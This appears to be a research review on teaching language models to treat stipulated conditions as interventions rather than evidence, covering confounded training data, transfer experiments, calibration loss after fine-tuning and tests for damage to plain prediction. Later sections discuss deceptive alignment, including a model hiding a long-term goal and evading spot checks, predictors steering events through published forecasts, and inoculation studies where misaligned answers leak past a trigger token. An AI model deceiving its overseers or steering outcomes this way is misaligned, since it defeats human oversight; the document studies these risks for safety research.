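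Observing x and setting x can lead to different predictions, so the paper recommends treating x and do(x) as entirely different symbols. Three binary tokens have 2³ = 8 possible pasts if all of them are observations. If each could also be an intervention, each has four possible values, giving 4³ = 64 pasts. The model needs training on each combination of set and observed tokens, with the right kind of teaching at each position. A prompt with ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 possible pasts if the user only observes and more than a million if the user can also set conditions. No training set could cover them all, so a useful model would have to generalize from the combinations it had seen.

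### Why recordings of experts are not enough

The procedure needs an expert available to say what they would do in situations the model has created. Recordings of experts are much easier to find, but they generally can't replace the expert. Vuorio and colleagues give the example of drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for ice they can't see. A self-driving car that learns from recordings of these drivers, but doesn't have the forecast, may treat its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice.

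When the model picks a different action from the recorded expert, the recording doesn't show what would have followed. Developers can't switch to another recording that begins with the model's action, because it may come from a different hidden situation. For example, every recording in which someone opens box 1 comes from a game with the prize in box 1. Collecting more recordings wouldn't fix this. *Shaking the foundations* leaves this as an open problem and says that any solution must include assumptions about the hidden variable.

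Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings are enough under strong assumptions. The hidden variable must stay fixed throughout each recording, there must be infinitely many recordings of infinite length, and the expert must keep trying every action in every state. One can then measure how often each arm pays out, separately from how often the expert pulls it, and use only the payouts to judge which recordings resemble the present situation. The expert at the gambling machine satisfies the last assumption by pulling every arm now and then, but the expert with the boxes does not, because they never open the wrong one. News stories about recalls are much more like the boxes example, since a company seldom recalls the same product repeatedly and hardly ever recalls one at random.

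A less demanding remedy is to train on recordings first and correct the model afterwards. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) tests this on a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of the first ten switches were the same in every game, while those of the last five changed. The experts in the recordings always knew the full code. A small transformer trained on these recordings learned that the lock opens once somebody has flipped the last few switches, and expected its own guesses to work too. After the researchers trained it further on games it had played itself, with its failures recorded, a measure of the gap between its predicted chance of success and the true one fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

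The model opened about as many locks as before (17.1 per cent, up from 16.3), because it still had no way of learning the last five settings in advance. A model that had never seen the experts opened 0.05 per cent. Most of the learning can therefore come from confounded recordings, and a later stage of training on interventions can correct the mistaken inference without an expert. That later stage requires feedback on the model's guesses, which is immediate with a padlock but unavailable for interest rates, because nobody can try them out freely.

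### Conditions that the user sets

For language models, *Shaking the foundations* treats tokens the model writes as interventions and tokens the user writes as observations. This is reasonable when the user reports something, as in "several customers have burned their hands". It gives the wrong result for "suppose the company recalled the kettle", because a model trained perfectly under this rule would treat the recall as evidence and put the probability of injury reports at 0.34. The theory therefore needs an extension to handle stipulated conditions.

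Part of this extension is already in place, because the model has to learn every token in both forms. The paper points out that nobody can tell in advance whether the user or the model will write a given stretch of text. But letting users mark their own words with the form meant for the model's would not be enough, because that form sets only the words, not the event they describe. If a user stipulated a recall this way, the probability that shops clear their shelves would stay at 0.14, when the user wants 0.95.

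To learn a mark for stipulations, a model would therefore need training examples in which someone sets the event itself. When developers impose recalls on randomly chosen kettles, their random draw serves the same purpose as the model's random choice in the second step.

The paper briefly discusses a similar case, in which people state the result they want, such as a win, and ask a model for actions that lead to it. Their choice of goal carries no information about the hidden situation, but a model that conditions on the goal will infer that the situation was favourable. For example, if asked how to win a hand of poker, it may assume the player has good cards.

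### Transfer to new causal graphs

Experiments on interventional training mostly use artificial worlds, in which the right answers are known. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained a transformer with 25.7 million parameters on simulated worlds of 5 to 12 variables. Each example gave the model some records from one world and asked what value Y would take if somebody set X to a certain number. The records were either observational, listing the values the variables happened to have, or interventional, listing the values after the simulator had set one of the variables.

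In each of the 50 test worlds, a hidden cause made Y tend to be low when X was high, although raising X actually raises Y. A model that copied the correlation would get the direction of the effect wrong. Xun compared three versions of the model, all trained only on questions about interventions but with different kinds of records before the question:

| Records before the question | Right direction | Little or no effect | Wrong direction |
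|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Both kinds | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The first row is unsurprising, because observational records can't determine the direction when there is a hidden cause, and the correlation was a good guide for most training questions. Xun had expected a larger share of interventional questions in training to help, but raising the share from none to all did not improve performance on direction when the records were observational.

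The second row is more worrying, because those records included interventions on X that showed what it does. The comparison is slightly unfair, since this version received only two interventional records and the third version received four. A cleaner test kept four interventional records and varied the number of observational ones. The model got the direction right in 31 of 37 worlds with one observational record, 22 with two and 17 with four. In a smaller test, Xun deleted the observational records, and the model was right in 7 of 9 worlds. The model had learned to use interventional evidence but relied on it less as observational evidence accumulated.

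A prompt with a stipulation usually also contains many ordinary observations, so the same thing could happen to a model trained on "set" and "observed" labels. Training on both kinds of evidence together did not prevent it here. A likely reason is that the two seldom conflicted in training. A better training set would include many cases where they do.

The version trained only on interventional records transferred fairly well to larger graphs. On new worlds with 13 to 16 variables, it got the direction right in 12 of the 16 cases where it produced a readable answer, and wrong in 2. Making the model larger did not help. When Xun repeated the training with 0.93 billion parameters, this version was right in only 14 of the 50 original worlds and mostly predicted little or no effect.

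Transfer to problems from another source was much worse. Xun converted questions from CLadder, a published collection of textbook causal problems, into the notation used in training. In 24 or 25 of the 27 problems where X lowers Y, the versions trained with interventional records answered that X raises Y. They had learned this from the training worlds, where the effect was always positive. Randomizing the direction during training fixed the problem on similar worlds for the version trained only on interventional records, but the bias towards positive effects remained on CLadder. Training on examples in which recalls always reduce injuries could leave a similar bias, which would be hard to notice until somebody asked about a harmful recall.

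Learning about interventions can also transfer to causal links that never appeared in training. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues trained a model to imitate an expert in a game with five variables, A to E. The causal graph linking the variables changed every game, and the expert began without knowing it. The expert set each variable in turn, watched what changed, and then made whatever change would most increase a target variable. In training, D never influenced E. In the test games, D was on the most important path to E or was itself the best variable to set. The model ran its own experiments, found the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best ones more often than those of simpler rules, such as following the correlations.

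This is compatible with the negative result about recordings, because the expert in these games had no private information and chose its actions based on experiments that the recordings included. A company that recalls a kettle after an internal inspection does have private information.

Lampinen and colleagues argue that the results are relevant to language models, whose training text includes many reports of interventions. They also gave Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, four worked examples of a game in which the player experiments to find out whether colour, shape or texture matters. When the examples covered only two of these properties, the model could handle the third only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

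In all of these tests, the model could intervene before it had to use what it learned. But a predictor asked what would happen after a recall can't order one to find out. The method that transferred uses the results of interventions, so it helps when the prompt or the training data includes such results.

### Transfer to new effects, programs and names

*Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes interventions in ordinary English. In its main puzzle, four children go to a party where the host hands out sweets. Anna is happy if she gets at least four sweets, and Bill if he gets at least six. Dave is happy if Anna and Bill are both happy, or if he gets at least ten sweets. The model is given the number of sweets each child gets and has to work out whether Dave is happy. It then has to answer again, supposing that Anna is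 happy (or not happy) "regardless of the candy distribution". This wording makes the intervention clear because it cuts the link between Anna's sweets and her mood.

The researchers fine-tuned Phi-3 mini, a small Microsoft model, on both kinds of question. They used three methods, two of which trained the model to prefer its own correct answers over its incorrect ones. They repeated the experiment with problems about breast cancer treatment, faults in power lines and school arithmetic. The table gives the average error rate on these three problems, across both kinds of question, relative to the rate before fine-tuning, so 0.5 means half as many errors. Each range covers the three methods.

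| Trained on | Tested on | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| A's effect on B | The same effect | 0.42–0.53 |
| A's effect on B | Another cause of B | 0.53–0.66 |
| A's effect on B, and B's on C | A's effect on C | 0.58–0.69 |
| A's effect on B, and A's on C | B's effect on C | 0.57–0.61 |
| A's effect on C, and B's on C | A's effect on B | 0.77–0.95 |
| A's effect on B | Another effect of A | 1.17–2.04 |

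The last row matters most for stipulations. Models fine-tuned on A's effect on one variable made more mistakes about its effect on another than models with no fine-tuning, and twice as many with one method. They had apparently learned what to answer when A changes, but not how to work out the consequences. Similarly, training a model on how recalls affect injuries could make it worse at predicting how recalls affect share prices. To avoid this, the training examples should cover many variables for every condition.

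These questions also omit the hardest part of intervening, which is inferring unstated background from what was observed. The puzzle's prompt gives the exact number of sweets each child received, so Anna being happy adds no information. In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier work for giving models all the background in this way. They built a training set from short computer programs with a hidden value.

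One of the programs draws a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8. If the input x is above 15, the output is x + r when r is below 5 and x times r otherwise. For smaller inputs, the output is r − x. Suppose the program received 10 and returned −4, and we want to know what it would have returned for 20 with the same r. Since r − 10 = −4, r was 6, so the answer is 20 × 6 = 120. Many of the programs leave several values of r possible, and the model has to list every answer that fits.

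The researchers trained small Qwen models on programs with simple "if" statements and compared two methods. Supervised fine-tuning had the model imitate solutions written by a larger model. Reinforcement learning let it try its own solutions and rewarded it only when the final answers were exactly right. For the model with 7 billion parameters, the percentages of exactly correct answers were:

| Programs | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
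|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
| Longer, with more nested conditions | 28.2 | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| Several hidden values | 17.9 | 23.3 | 36.3 |
| "While" loops | 3.3 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

Reinforcement learning on code alone also improved results on arithmetic word problems with a hidden quantity, such as an unknown service fee. Supervised fine-tuning made those results worse. According to another model's review of the written reasoning, the models trained by reinforcement learning usually followed the right steps on the harder programs and mainly made calculation errors. Models trained on written solutions often abandoned the method and assumed a convenient value for r.

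This is the best evidence here that counterfactual training on one kind of material can help with another. But the training teaches only part of what a stipulation requires. The hidden number doesn't influence the input, so there is no confounder, and the input is never evidence about the hidden number. A model could master all of these programs and still treat an imposed recall as evidence of a fault.

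*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) cites earlier work in which models fine-tuned to recover causal graphs from statistics did very well on familiar examples but very poorly when the researchers renamed the variables. Similarly, a model that learns to treat "set: the company recalled the kettle" as an intervention might not do the same for "set: the manufacturer withdrew the toaster". The paper also proves a limit on how well fine-tuning and worked examples can teach a model to tell apart graphs that produce similar observational data. This limit is less directly relevant here, and it doesn't rule out learning from interventions, which can distinguish such graphs.

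### Sources of examples for ordinary text

Simulators can supply as many examples as needed, with answers that are correct for the simulated world. These examples would mainly teach a model that a condition labeled "set" is not evidence about its usual causes. They can't teach what recalls do in reality, and a simulator with the wrong rules would teach false effects unless each example included the rules. Variety is important here too. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small transformers on pairs of numbers in which y was a multiple of x plus some noise. A special token pointed to one pair, and the model had to predict y for a new x, keeping the noise from that pair unchanged. Error was smaller when the multiples and noise in training were more varied, including on test data from a different distribution.

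Programs offer the same control and can express more complicated rules. To include the confounder that Vashishtha and colleagues left out, a program could draw a fault at random, use it to decide whether to issue a recall, and print the decision. In half of the examples, an extra line would overwrite the decision with "recall" before the program printed it, so the recall would no longer be evidence of a fault. For a counterfactual, developers could repeat only the runs without a recall, using the same random numbers but imposing a recall. These examples would teach a model which beliefs to leave unchanged when the order of causes is written out, but news stories don't set out that order as a program does.

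Randomized trials show what happens when somebody imposes a condition. They would be most useful alongside observational reports of the same condition. In the drug example, the observational reports would make the drug look helpful, and the trial would show that it lowers survival. Trial reports also describe the patients before treatment. In ordinary practice, most people who take the drug have hypertension, but in a trial hypertension would be about equally common in both groups. Questions about hypertension in trial patients would therefore teach the model directly not to infer the cause of a condition that somebody set.

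Trials have their own limits as training data. They give average effects and can't show what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment. Some patients don't take the treatment assigned to them, so researchers often control only whether patients are offered a drug, not whether they take it. Trials also cover only what people are willing and able to randomize, such as medicines and web page designs.

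AI agents that use tools could produce many interventions. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026), an agent's action counts as do(X) when the agent's own decision fixes X independently of X's usual causes. Running code or writing to a database can meet this condition. Rephrasing a prompt to the same language model doesn't, because the result comes from the process the agent is reasoning about. Restarting a server whenever it looks slow also fails, because restarts will then go together with faults in the log. To meet the condition, developers would have to make the agent restart some servers at random. The resulting data would teach a model about servers, and perhaps about the intervention label in general, but Chang and Geng leave training a language model on this kind of evidence to future work.

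People could say what an intervention would change in ordinary stories. This would teach the model what people believe about causes. Those beliefs are reliable enough to tell that a fault comes before a recall, but much less reliable about interest rates. CoBe's expert raters often disagreed about whole rewrites, even of short scenarios. Simpler questions, such as whether one event could have affected another, would probably get more consistent answers, and would still provide the causal judgments that simulators and code leave out.

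Language models could answer the same questions at far lower cost. In the method from *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, a model answers yes-or-no questions about whether one variable changes when somebody sets another, and a separate program uses the answers to adjust the probabilities of the candidate graphs. Combining many answers can reduce the effect of random mistakes but not of a consistent bias. The flagship models in CoBe had such a bias, since they often rewrote the causes of a condition to match it. Training on their labels would teach the next model the same evidential reading. *Shaking the foundations* warns of a similar loop, in which a model's text enters the training data and confirms the model's delusions.

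A safer method is to have a simulator or a program determine the answer and a language model write only the prose. In one of Hüyük and colleagues' methods, the rules of the puzzle similarly determined each "yes" or "no", and a larger model wrote the explanation. The prose can still hint at a fault, though. A language model asked for a story about an imposed recall may add a worried engineer or a cracked heating element, because stories about recalls usually contain such details. Developers could check for this by removing the laboratory result from each story and asking a second model whether the kettle is faulty. If it finds the fault more likely than one in ten across the "set" stories, the first model has written the usual cause of a recall back into them.

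## What such training does to plain prediction

Training on "set" examples can also affect how a model handles ordinary text. Plain prediction means giving the probabilities that match the training data, with no special treatment of conditions. For a newspaper report of a recall, the matching probability of injury reports is 0.34. A model that learns to treat stipulations properly but also gives 0.068 for the newspaper report has become worse at plain prediction.

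### The cost of answering the wrong question

P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) are different functions, and a model that sees only x has to settle on one number. The usual logarithmic penalty, called log loss, is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Since injury reports follow 34 per cent of ordinary recalls, a model that answers q has an average penalty of

−0.34 ln q − 0.66 ln(1 − q)

This loss is lowest at q = 0.34, where it equals 0.64 nats. At q = 0.068 it is 0.96 nats. Giving the interventional answer about ordinary recalls therefore adds about 0.32 nats per case, which is half the unavoidable loss. The opposite mistake, answering 0.34 about recalls imposed at random, adds 0.21 nats.

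If the training data contain equal numbers of ordinary and imposed recalls, with nothing to tell them apart, the best single answer is 0.204, which is wrong for both. A mark removes this conflict in principle because it makes x and do(x) different inputs. The total penalty then splits into two parts, each depending on only one answer, so the model can minimize both by answering 0.34 for ordinary recalls and 0.068 for imposed ones. For this reason, *Shaking the foundations* recommends treating x and do(x) as different symbols.

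A neural network uses the same weights to answer questions about a stipulated recall, do(recall), and a recall reported in the news, so correcting its answer about the first can also change its answer about the second. A lookup table with a separate row for each input would avoid this trade-off. Developers can't simply remove the sharing from a neural network, because it also lets the model apply what it learns about kettles to toasters.

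### Leaks from marked to unmarked text

The closest evidence on whether a mark keeps two behaviours apart comes from a safety technique called inoculation. Developers fine-tune a model on an unwanted trait while the prompt asks for that trait, hoping that the model won't show it under other prompts. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that a model trained this way may learn to express the trait only when a cue is present. The separation was imperfect, because only cues whose meaning suited the trait worked, and inoculating against one trait sometimes changed another. For example, inoculating models against writing in Spanish affected, for unclear reasons, how much they learned to write in capitals.

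*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) measured leakage directly. The researchers fine-tuned a model on risky advice, using system prompts that all contained an invented token, then tested it without the token. On questions like those in training, the rate of misaligned answers rose from zero before fine-tuning to 0.21 afterwards, even with an ordinary prompt. The rate was higher when the prompt mentioned quarantine (0.51), a simulation (0.43) or a sandbox (0.38). The researchers had chosen these words by asking models for synonyms of the token.

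Both kinds of leak would matter for stipulations, and the second would be harder to notice. A mark such as "imposed from outside" is close in meaning to phrases in ordinary news, such as "the regulator ordered a recall". Regulators who order real recalls have usually found something wrong, so that phrase should raise the probability of a fault. If the mark's effect had spread to the phrase, the model would leave the probability at 0.10. Using a meaningless symbol as the mark might not help, since the invented token also had synonyms. A better precaution is to include phrases like "ordered a recall" in the training data without the mark and with their ordinary outcomes, much as Sutradhar and Roger included questions without a tag.

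### Predicting whoever wrote the labels

*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes two possible results of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people approve of. Under the paper's "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", the model still predicts text, but under a condition that training has built in, such as that the text's author is a very helpful AI. The other possibility is that training has produced an agent that pursues reward. The authors consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. Even if it is true, several conditions would earn the same reward, including that the text's author is an AI pretending to be helpful.

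Training on counterfactual labels has a similar ambiguity. A model could fit the same examples by predicting what would happen if somebody imposed a recall, or by predicting what the labellers would write about one. Hubinger and colleagues expect supervised fine-tuning to be mostly harmless because it continues pre-training. They are more worried about data selected for a reason other than representing the world, since no clear "camera" corresponds to such data. Hand-written counterfactuals are an example. They come from a person imagining an outcome, so a good predictor will learn to predict what that person would write.

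Suppose half of the labellers make the mistake that was common in CoBe and infer a fault from an imposed recall. Injury reports will then appear in 20.4 per cent of the labellers' answers overall. On these labels, a model that correctly answers 0.068 has a loss about 0.10 nats per case higher than one that answers 0.204. Training therefore pushes a correct model towards the labellers' mistake, and this would appear as an improvement on a test set written by the same people.

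Bengio and colleagues' notation offers a partial defence. Developers could record each label as a communication act, such as "labeller 12 wrote that injury reports would follow", and leave the model to infer whether the claim is true. But the label would then no longer directly train the model to answer do(recall), which was the reason for collecting it.

### A target that depends on the designers

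For plain prediction, the data determine the best answer whatever the developers believe, but they often don't determine the best answer to an interventional question, as the interest-rate example showed. Two companies could train predictors that agree about every unmarked sentence but differ on the probability of persistent inflation under do(no rise), giving 0.45 and 0.17, because their labellers believe different causal accounts. A user would see only a number that looked like any other prediction.

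The problem is smaller when someone has run the experiment, and it disappears in a simulator, whose rules determine the answer. In the Scientist AI design, the target is the Bayesian posterior, which follows from the training data and a prior over causal models. Nobody has to label each intervention by hand, so the designers' judgment enters mainly through the prior and the preparation of the data. Bengio and colleagues want a broad, neutral prior, such as one that favours causal models with short descriptions. Their safety argument excludes cases where someone has engineered the prior or data to steer the outcome.

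One general prior is easier to inspect than a million separate labels, but it still depends on judgment. Where the evidence can't distinguish two accounts of inflation, a prior of this kind would favour whichever was shorter to write down, and brevity is a weak reason to believe an account.

### Whether prediction is still a simple goal

Hubinger and colleagues also preferred plain predictors because training seemed unlikely to give them hidden goals. They worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model has a different long-term goal and predicts well during training only because doing so serves that goal. Training may favour simple solutions, and a hidden goal may be simpler than the intended one if the intended one is complicated. "Satisfy human preferences" is complicated even for a model that understands the world, because the model still has to work out which facts about people count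 as their preferences. Prediction is much simpler, because any capable model already needs a good model of the world, and the goal of minimizing log loss adds almost no complexity to that.

The main complication is the "camera", the model's representation of how the world turns into training data. A deceptive model needs something similar, a way to tell how well it is achieving its own goal in any situation. The authors think the outcome probably depends on which of the two is simpler, and they suggest keeping data collection as straightforward as possible.

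Training on do() need not add much complexity. A model that already represents causes could learn one general rule, which is to leave beliefs about a condition's causes alone and update beliefs about its effects. The user also states the condition in the prompt, which avoids the added complexity attributed to reinforcement learning, where the model has to encode the condition in its weights.

The argument is much weaker if people label the examples by deciding case by case what to hold fixed, when the change begins and which side effects count. The model then has to learn what those people consider a reasonable counterfactual, which is closer to satisfying human preferences than to predicting the data. Examples generated by a program with explicit rules are better in this respect, even if their worlds are less realistic.

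Counterfactual answers are also hard to check against reality, which gives a deceptive model more freedom to answer as it likes. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this but don't think spot checks would offer much protection, since a deceptive model might recognise a check or gamble that nobody would check a particular answer. They put more hope in preventing such models from arising. Pre-training helps with this because it doesn't directly reward long-term planning and at first gives the model little reason to learn about its own situation. Do-examples that use the ordinary log loss still wouldn't directly reward long-term planning, but examples that describe the model's own published forecasts might give it more reason to learn about its situation.

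### What the Scientist AI design guarantees

Bengio and colleagues address hidden goals by restricting what training can reward. Their condition, consequence-invariance, forbids any training signal that favours a predictor because of the effects its published answers would have. One possible do-query is whether publishing a price forecast would cause a crash. Training penalises the model for predicting the crash badly but never for causing one, so do-queries add no reward for steering events. If a published forecast moves the market, the results can enter the dataset for a later model but can't affect the current training run.

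Formally, if we relabel future events in a way that preserves the past and all prior probabilities, training must treat the relabelled predictor exactly as it treats the original. The paper applies the same symmetry to a finished predictor in its example of the marker whose steps depend on the published forecast, where swapping left and right is an allowed relabelling. A predictor with this symmetry that pushes the marker right when it is at 3 must push it equally hard to the left when it is at −3. It therefore can't steer the marker to 5 from both 3 and −3, because it would have to push right in both cases. The paper notes that it could still steer the marker to zero, which is its own mirror image.

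The paper proves some of its claims and only argues for others:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The ideal predictor is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| There is an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor | Proved under assumptions about training |
| That upper bound is small | Argued |
| A training objective that rewards consequences breaks the formal symmetry | Argued |
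| Next-token predictions remain recoverable | Argued |

None of the proofs shows that learning do() leaves plain prediction intact. Consequence-invariance concerns goals, and even a predictor that gives everything the same probability satisfies it.

One of the paper's suggestions could also help with accuracy. Developers would split the training objective into one part for explaining existing data and another for predicting future consequences. The second part would use the first part's conclusions without sending corrections back, so a mistake about an imposed recall couldn't alter the model's explanation of past recalls. The authors have not yet analysed whether this satisfies their formal requirement. The protection would also be incomplete if a single network answered both kinds of query, since correcting one kind of answer would still change weights used for the other.

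The recoverability claim is that a predictor of statements can still predict the next token, as an ordinary language model does. Given the opening of a text and a possible next token, the predictor can assign a probability to the statement "this text continues in one of the ways that begin with that token," because the statement is either true or false. Doing this for every token in the vocabulary yields a next-token prediction. Bengio and colleagues argue that their records contain everything in the original text plus labels, so a predictor that approximates its target well keeps the necessary information.

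This is a good argument that the format loses nothing, but it assumes that the predictor approximates its target well, including on unmarked queries. Training on interventions might worsen that approximation. The authors call the claim an engineering requirement and haven't tested it. Their design avoids one source of damage by training a new network on the whole mixture instead of adding do-statements to a finished language model. Demski's proposal in *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* likewise builds its queries into training to protect the model's statistical integrity.

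### How earlier fine-tuning has changed predictors

Most of the evidence on fine-tuning comes from turning predictors into assistants, which is a different kind of training but still shows what can go wrong. A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a 70 per cent probability happen about 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the pre-trained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that later training worsened its calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a general pattern and attributes it partly to developers measuring accuracy but not calibration.

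*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after instruction tuning. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on average, but calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, rose from 0.06 to 0.19, and to 0.22 with the chat format. The change can be larger on harder questions. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that the calibration error of Google's Gemma-3-27B rose from 0.04 to 0.48 on a difficult exam, while its accuracy fell slightly.

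In the six-model study, the researchers also placed each possible answer in turn in either the user's message or the model's own. The tuned models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own, depending on how the researchers asked. The researchers had chosen the answers, so an answer's position carried no information. The models gave extra weight to words that *Shaking the foundations* would have them treat as no evidence.

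The type of further training seems to matter more than whether a model is trained further. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why log loss favours calibration. If a model is right only 60 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident, lowering its confidence in those cases would reduce its loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss, and they assume that training finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. Over 650 evaluations broadly support this, since pre-trained models were usually well calibrated when they answered directly. Reasoning step by step broke their calibration on mathematics problems, where a model can't easily tell in advance what answer it will reach.

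In one family of models, a version with only supervised fine-tuning was better calibrated than one that had also learned from preferences between answers. This is encouraging for training on interventions, which can use log loss on actual or simulated outcomes. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that supervised instruction tuning made models overconfident on a multiple-choice exam. The two results are compatible because log loss encourages calibration only on the kind of data it is applied to. Training on thousands of imposed recalls should therefore make a model calibrated about imposed recalls, but developers would have to keep ordinary news in the training mixture to protect its other predictions.

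Other studies measure how well models predict what people do. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used nearly 26 million responses from psychology experiments. In almost every comparison, assistants gave people's real responses lower probabilities than the pre-trained models they came from did. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning, but it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Less random output could not fully explain the effect. Fine-tuning can improve prediction when it rewards prediction. Centaur, a model fine-tuned to predict human responses, improved by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks that were not in its training data.

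*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reports a much larger gap in games with several rounds, such as bargaining. Across 120 pairs of models, the pre-trained version predicted people's choices better in 213 contests and the assistant in 22. The result reversed for one-off games and lotteries, where people are closer to textbook behaviour. The paper concludes that assistants predict what people ought to do. A model trained on tidy causal exercises could develop a similar bias, predicting well in cases that resemble a textbook and badly in messy ones. Asking the assistants to predict what a human would do barely helped, so leaving out the intervention mark might not fully restore plain prediction either.

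Fine-tuning can also reduce the variety of a model's predictions. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found that instruction tuning makes output less varied and increases log loss on text written by people. In Hubinger and colleagues' explanation, pre-training penalises a model for giving low probability to anything people write, so the model has to cover everything. Learning from approval penalises it for writing things people dislike, which it can avoid by repeating a few safe answers. Given a stipulated recall, such a model might describe one standard aftermath and neglect the less common ones.

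The loss of variety isn't inevitable. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that models trained with its method matched the intended range of answers better than the original pre-trained models did, while ordinary post-training made the match worse. Training may also damage stored knowledge, as Yamin and colleagues suspected when their small models handled irrelevant premises badly.

### Tests for damage

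The most direct test is to measure log loss on unmarked text before and after the new training. An average over a whole corpus would probably hide the problem. If one token in 100,000 depends on a condition like the recall, an extra loss of 0.32 nats on every such token would raise the average by only 0.000003 nats. Developers need a separate test set of ordinary passages in which the condition and the outcome share a hidden cause, including some with phrases that resemble the mark, such as "ordered a recall".

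Even on that set, log loss is insensitive to small leaks. Suppose the model moves a tenth of the way from the evidential answer to the interventional one and gives 0.313 instead of 0.34. This raises the loss by only 0.0017 nats per recall, and reliably distinguishing 0.313 from 0.34 would take about 1,200 recalls with known outcomes. It is easier to compare the model's answers on the same passages before and after the training, because the drop is visible without any outcomes. Outcomes are still needed to tell whether a change is damage or a correction.

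Calibration tests can also miss the damage. Injury reports appear for 6.8 per cent of all products, so a model that answers 0.068 for every product is perfectly calibrated overall, even though it no longer uses recalls as evidence. Developers would have to check calibration separately for recalled products, 34 per cent of which have injury reports.

Comparing the probability of a fault with and without a do-statement isn't enough on its own either, as these possible results show:

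| Model after training | Fault, no recall mentioned | Fault, recall observed | Fault, recall set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works as intended | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Ignores the mark | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Treats every recall as set | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Has an inflated base rate | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

The last two models pass that comparison. Only the middle column shows that one of the models treats every recall as a stipulation. The inflated base rate, which could come from training on too many stories about faulty kettles, shows up only in a comparison with the original model or with real products.

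If a test finds damage, the cause may be fine-tuning in general rather than the do-examples. To tell which, developers could give another copy of the original model the same amount of training on ordinary text. They could also train a third copy on the same stories without marks, to measure how much the marks protect plain prediction.

To prevent damage, Hubinger and colleagues suggest mixing pre-training data into later training or adding a KL penalty, which grows as a model's probabilities move away from the original model's. They propose both for reinforcement learning, but either could help here. Developers should apply the penalty only to unmarked text, where the original answer of 0.34 is the one to keep. On marked queries, the penalty would pull the answer about an imposed recall back towards 0.34.
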